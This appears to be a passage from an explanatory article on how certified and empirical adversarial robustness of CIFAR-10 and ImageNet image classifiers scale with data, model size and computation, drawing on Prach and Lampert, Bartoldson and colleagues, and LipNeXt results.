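Training longer on the same images helped much less, and the gains shrank as training continued. Convolutional and fully connected networks reached similar certified accuracy if they trained long enough, although convolutions help greatly in ordinary image classification.

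At 5 points per doubling, going from 62% to 95% would take almost seven doublings, or about 5 million images. The true number is probably higher, because the gains on MNIST flattened as accuracy approached 100%.

Prach and Lampert suggest that the steady gain from each doubling of the training set comes from nearby examples. If only the few nearest training images affect a prediction, the chance that the nth image is among them is proportional to 1/n, and the sum of these chances grows logarithmically with the number of images. They estimate that distances between CIFAR-10 images behave as they would in about 28 dimensions, so doubling the training set brings the nearest neighbour only about 2.5% closer. Getting neighbours at an L2 distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images, which makes a nearest-neighbour classifier impractical.

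### Is the network too small?

Lack of capacity does not explain the result on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained a fully connected 1-Lipschitz network for 3,000 passes without the usual random changes to the images. It reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. The network was therefore large enough to fit the 50,000 training images, though a much larger training set might need a larger network.

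The special layers are not the obstacle either. Prach and Lampert designed one network that they could train for either clean or certified accuracy by changing a single setting in the loss. It had 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified accuracy with one value, 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy with another, and did not do well on both with any value.

They then looked for a counterpart of the tiny feature in real images. They split the images into 3,072 *principal components*, directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. The components after the first 512 contain only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network given only these components still classified 85% of test images correctly, but a 1-Lipschitz network could certify only 9% of its training images. The table shows results for other selections of components, with certificates at 36/255.

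| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on training images | 1-Lipschitz network, certified on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The third row resembles the artificial problem. A network can fit the large components robustly, but it generalises poorly from them. It generalises well from the small components, which are too fragile to certify. The second row weakens the comparison, because an ordinary network reaches 91% without any of the most fragile components. CIFAR-10 therefore has fragile features that help classification, but a classifier can do without most of them and lose only about 3 points of accuracy.

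### Generated images

Prach and Lampert also trained on up to a million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10 and found that certified accuracy kept rising. The gains eventually shrank for 1-Lipschitz networks of a fixed size, while the estimates for randomized smoothing continued to improve.

A million images is 20 times the original training set, or 4.3 doublings. If each doubling added 5 points, certified accuracy would rise from 62% to about 84%. The best 1-Lipschitz network at the time reached 78.1% with a million generated images, and LipNeXt has since reached 81.7%. Both results are below 84%, and both networks differ from Prach and Lampert's in more than their data, so generated images probably add less than real ones would.

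Lower image quality may be one reason. The 78.1% figure also depended on outside data, because the developers used a model trained on 940 million other images to filter the generated ones.

### How much computation would robustness take?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how adversarial training improves with scale. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10 against L∞ attacks of up to 8/255, so their results concern empirical rather than certified robustness.

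The fitted formula divides the loss into a part that shrinks as the network grows, a part that shrinks as the training set grows, and a part that remains however large both become. Image quality affects the last two. With high-quality images, the best network size grew in proportion to computation to the power 0.56, and the best number of images to the power 0.43. With ten times the computation, the best network is therefore 3.6 times as large and the best training set 2.7 times as large. With the poorest images, the powers were 0.73 and 0.27, so extra images helped less.

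Earlier networks had not used this balance. A network a third the size of the previous record holder, using the same computation, was 1 percentage point more accurate under attack. The best network trained on 300 million generated images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 74% accuracy under attack.

The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is up to a billion times as many as the 74% network used, and would take 25,000 H100 processors about 3,000 years.

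In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the other 10% to attacks that changed the image so much that its original label no longer fit. A network that agreed with people on every image would therefore score about 90%.

The figure of 10³⁰ is based on the training methods and network designs of 2024. Better methods and designs could lower it, as the more efficient balance already did on a small scale.

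### Which limit applies where

Comparing results on training and test images helps to show whether model size or data is the limit. A network that is too small cannot certify even its training images, while one trained on too little data certifies them but does worse on new ones. Huster and colleagues' small MNIST networks showed the first pattern, with modest certificates on both sets. Prach and Lampert's CIFAR-10 network showed the second, with 93% certified on training images and 62% on test images. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap after adversarial training.

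On CIFAR-10, then, a shortage of data limits current networks more than their size does. The largest LipNeXt overfitted until Hu and colleagues added generated images. Prach and Lampert's shrinking gains at a fixed size are consistent with this. Adding a million images to the original 50,000 also raises nd from 154 million to 3.2 billion, so the law of robustness predicts that more parameters are needed, but only for models that fit noise.

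On ImageNet, the evidence for larger networks is stronger, because certified accuracy kept rising as LipNeXt grew wider. More data may also help, since BRONet, trained with generated images, nearly matched the certified accuracy of a much larger LipNeXt at a radius of 36/255.
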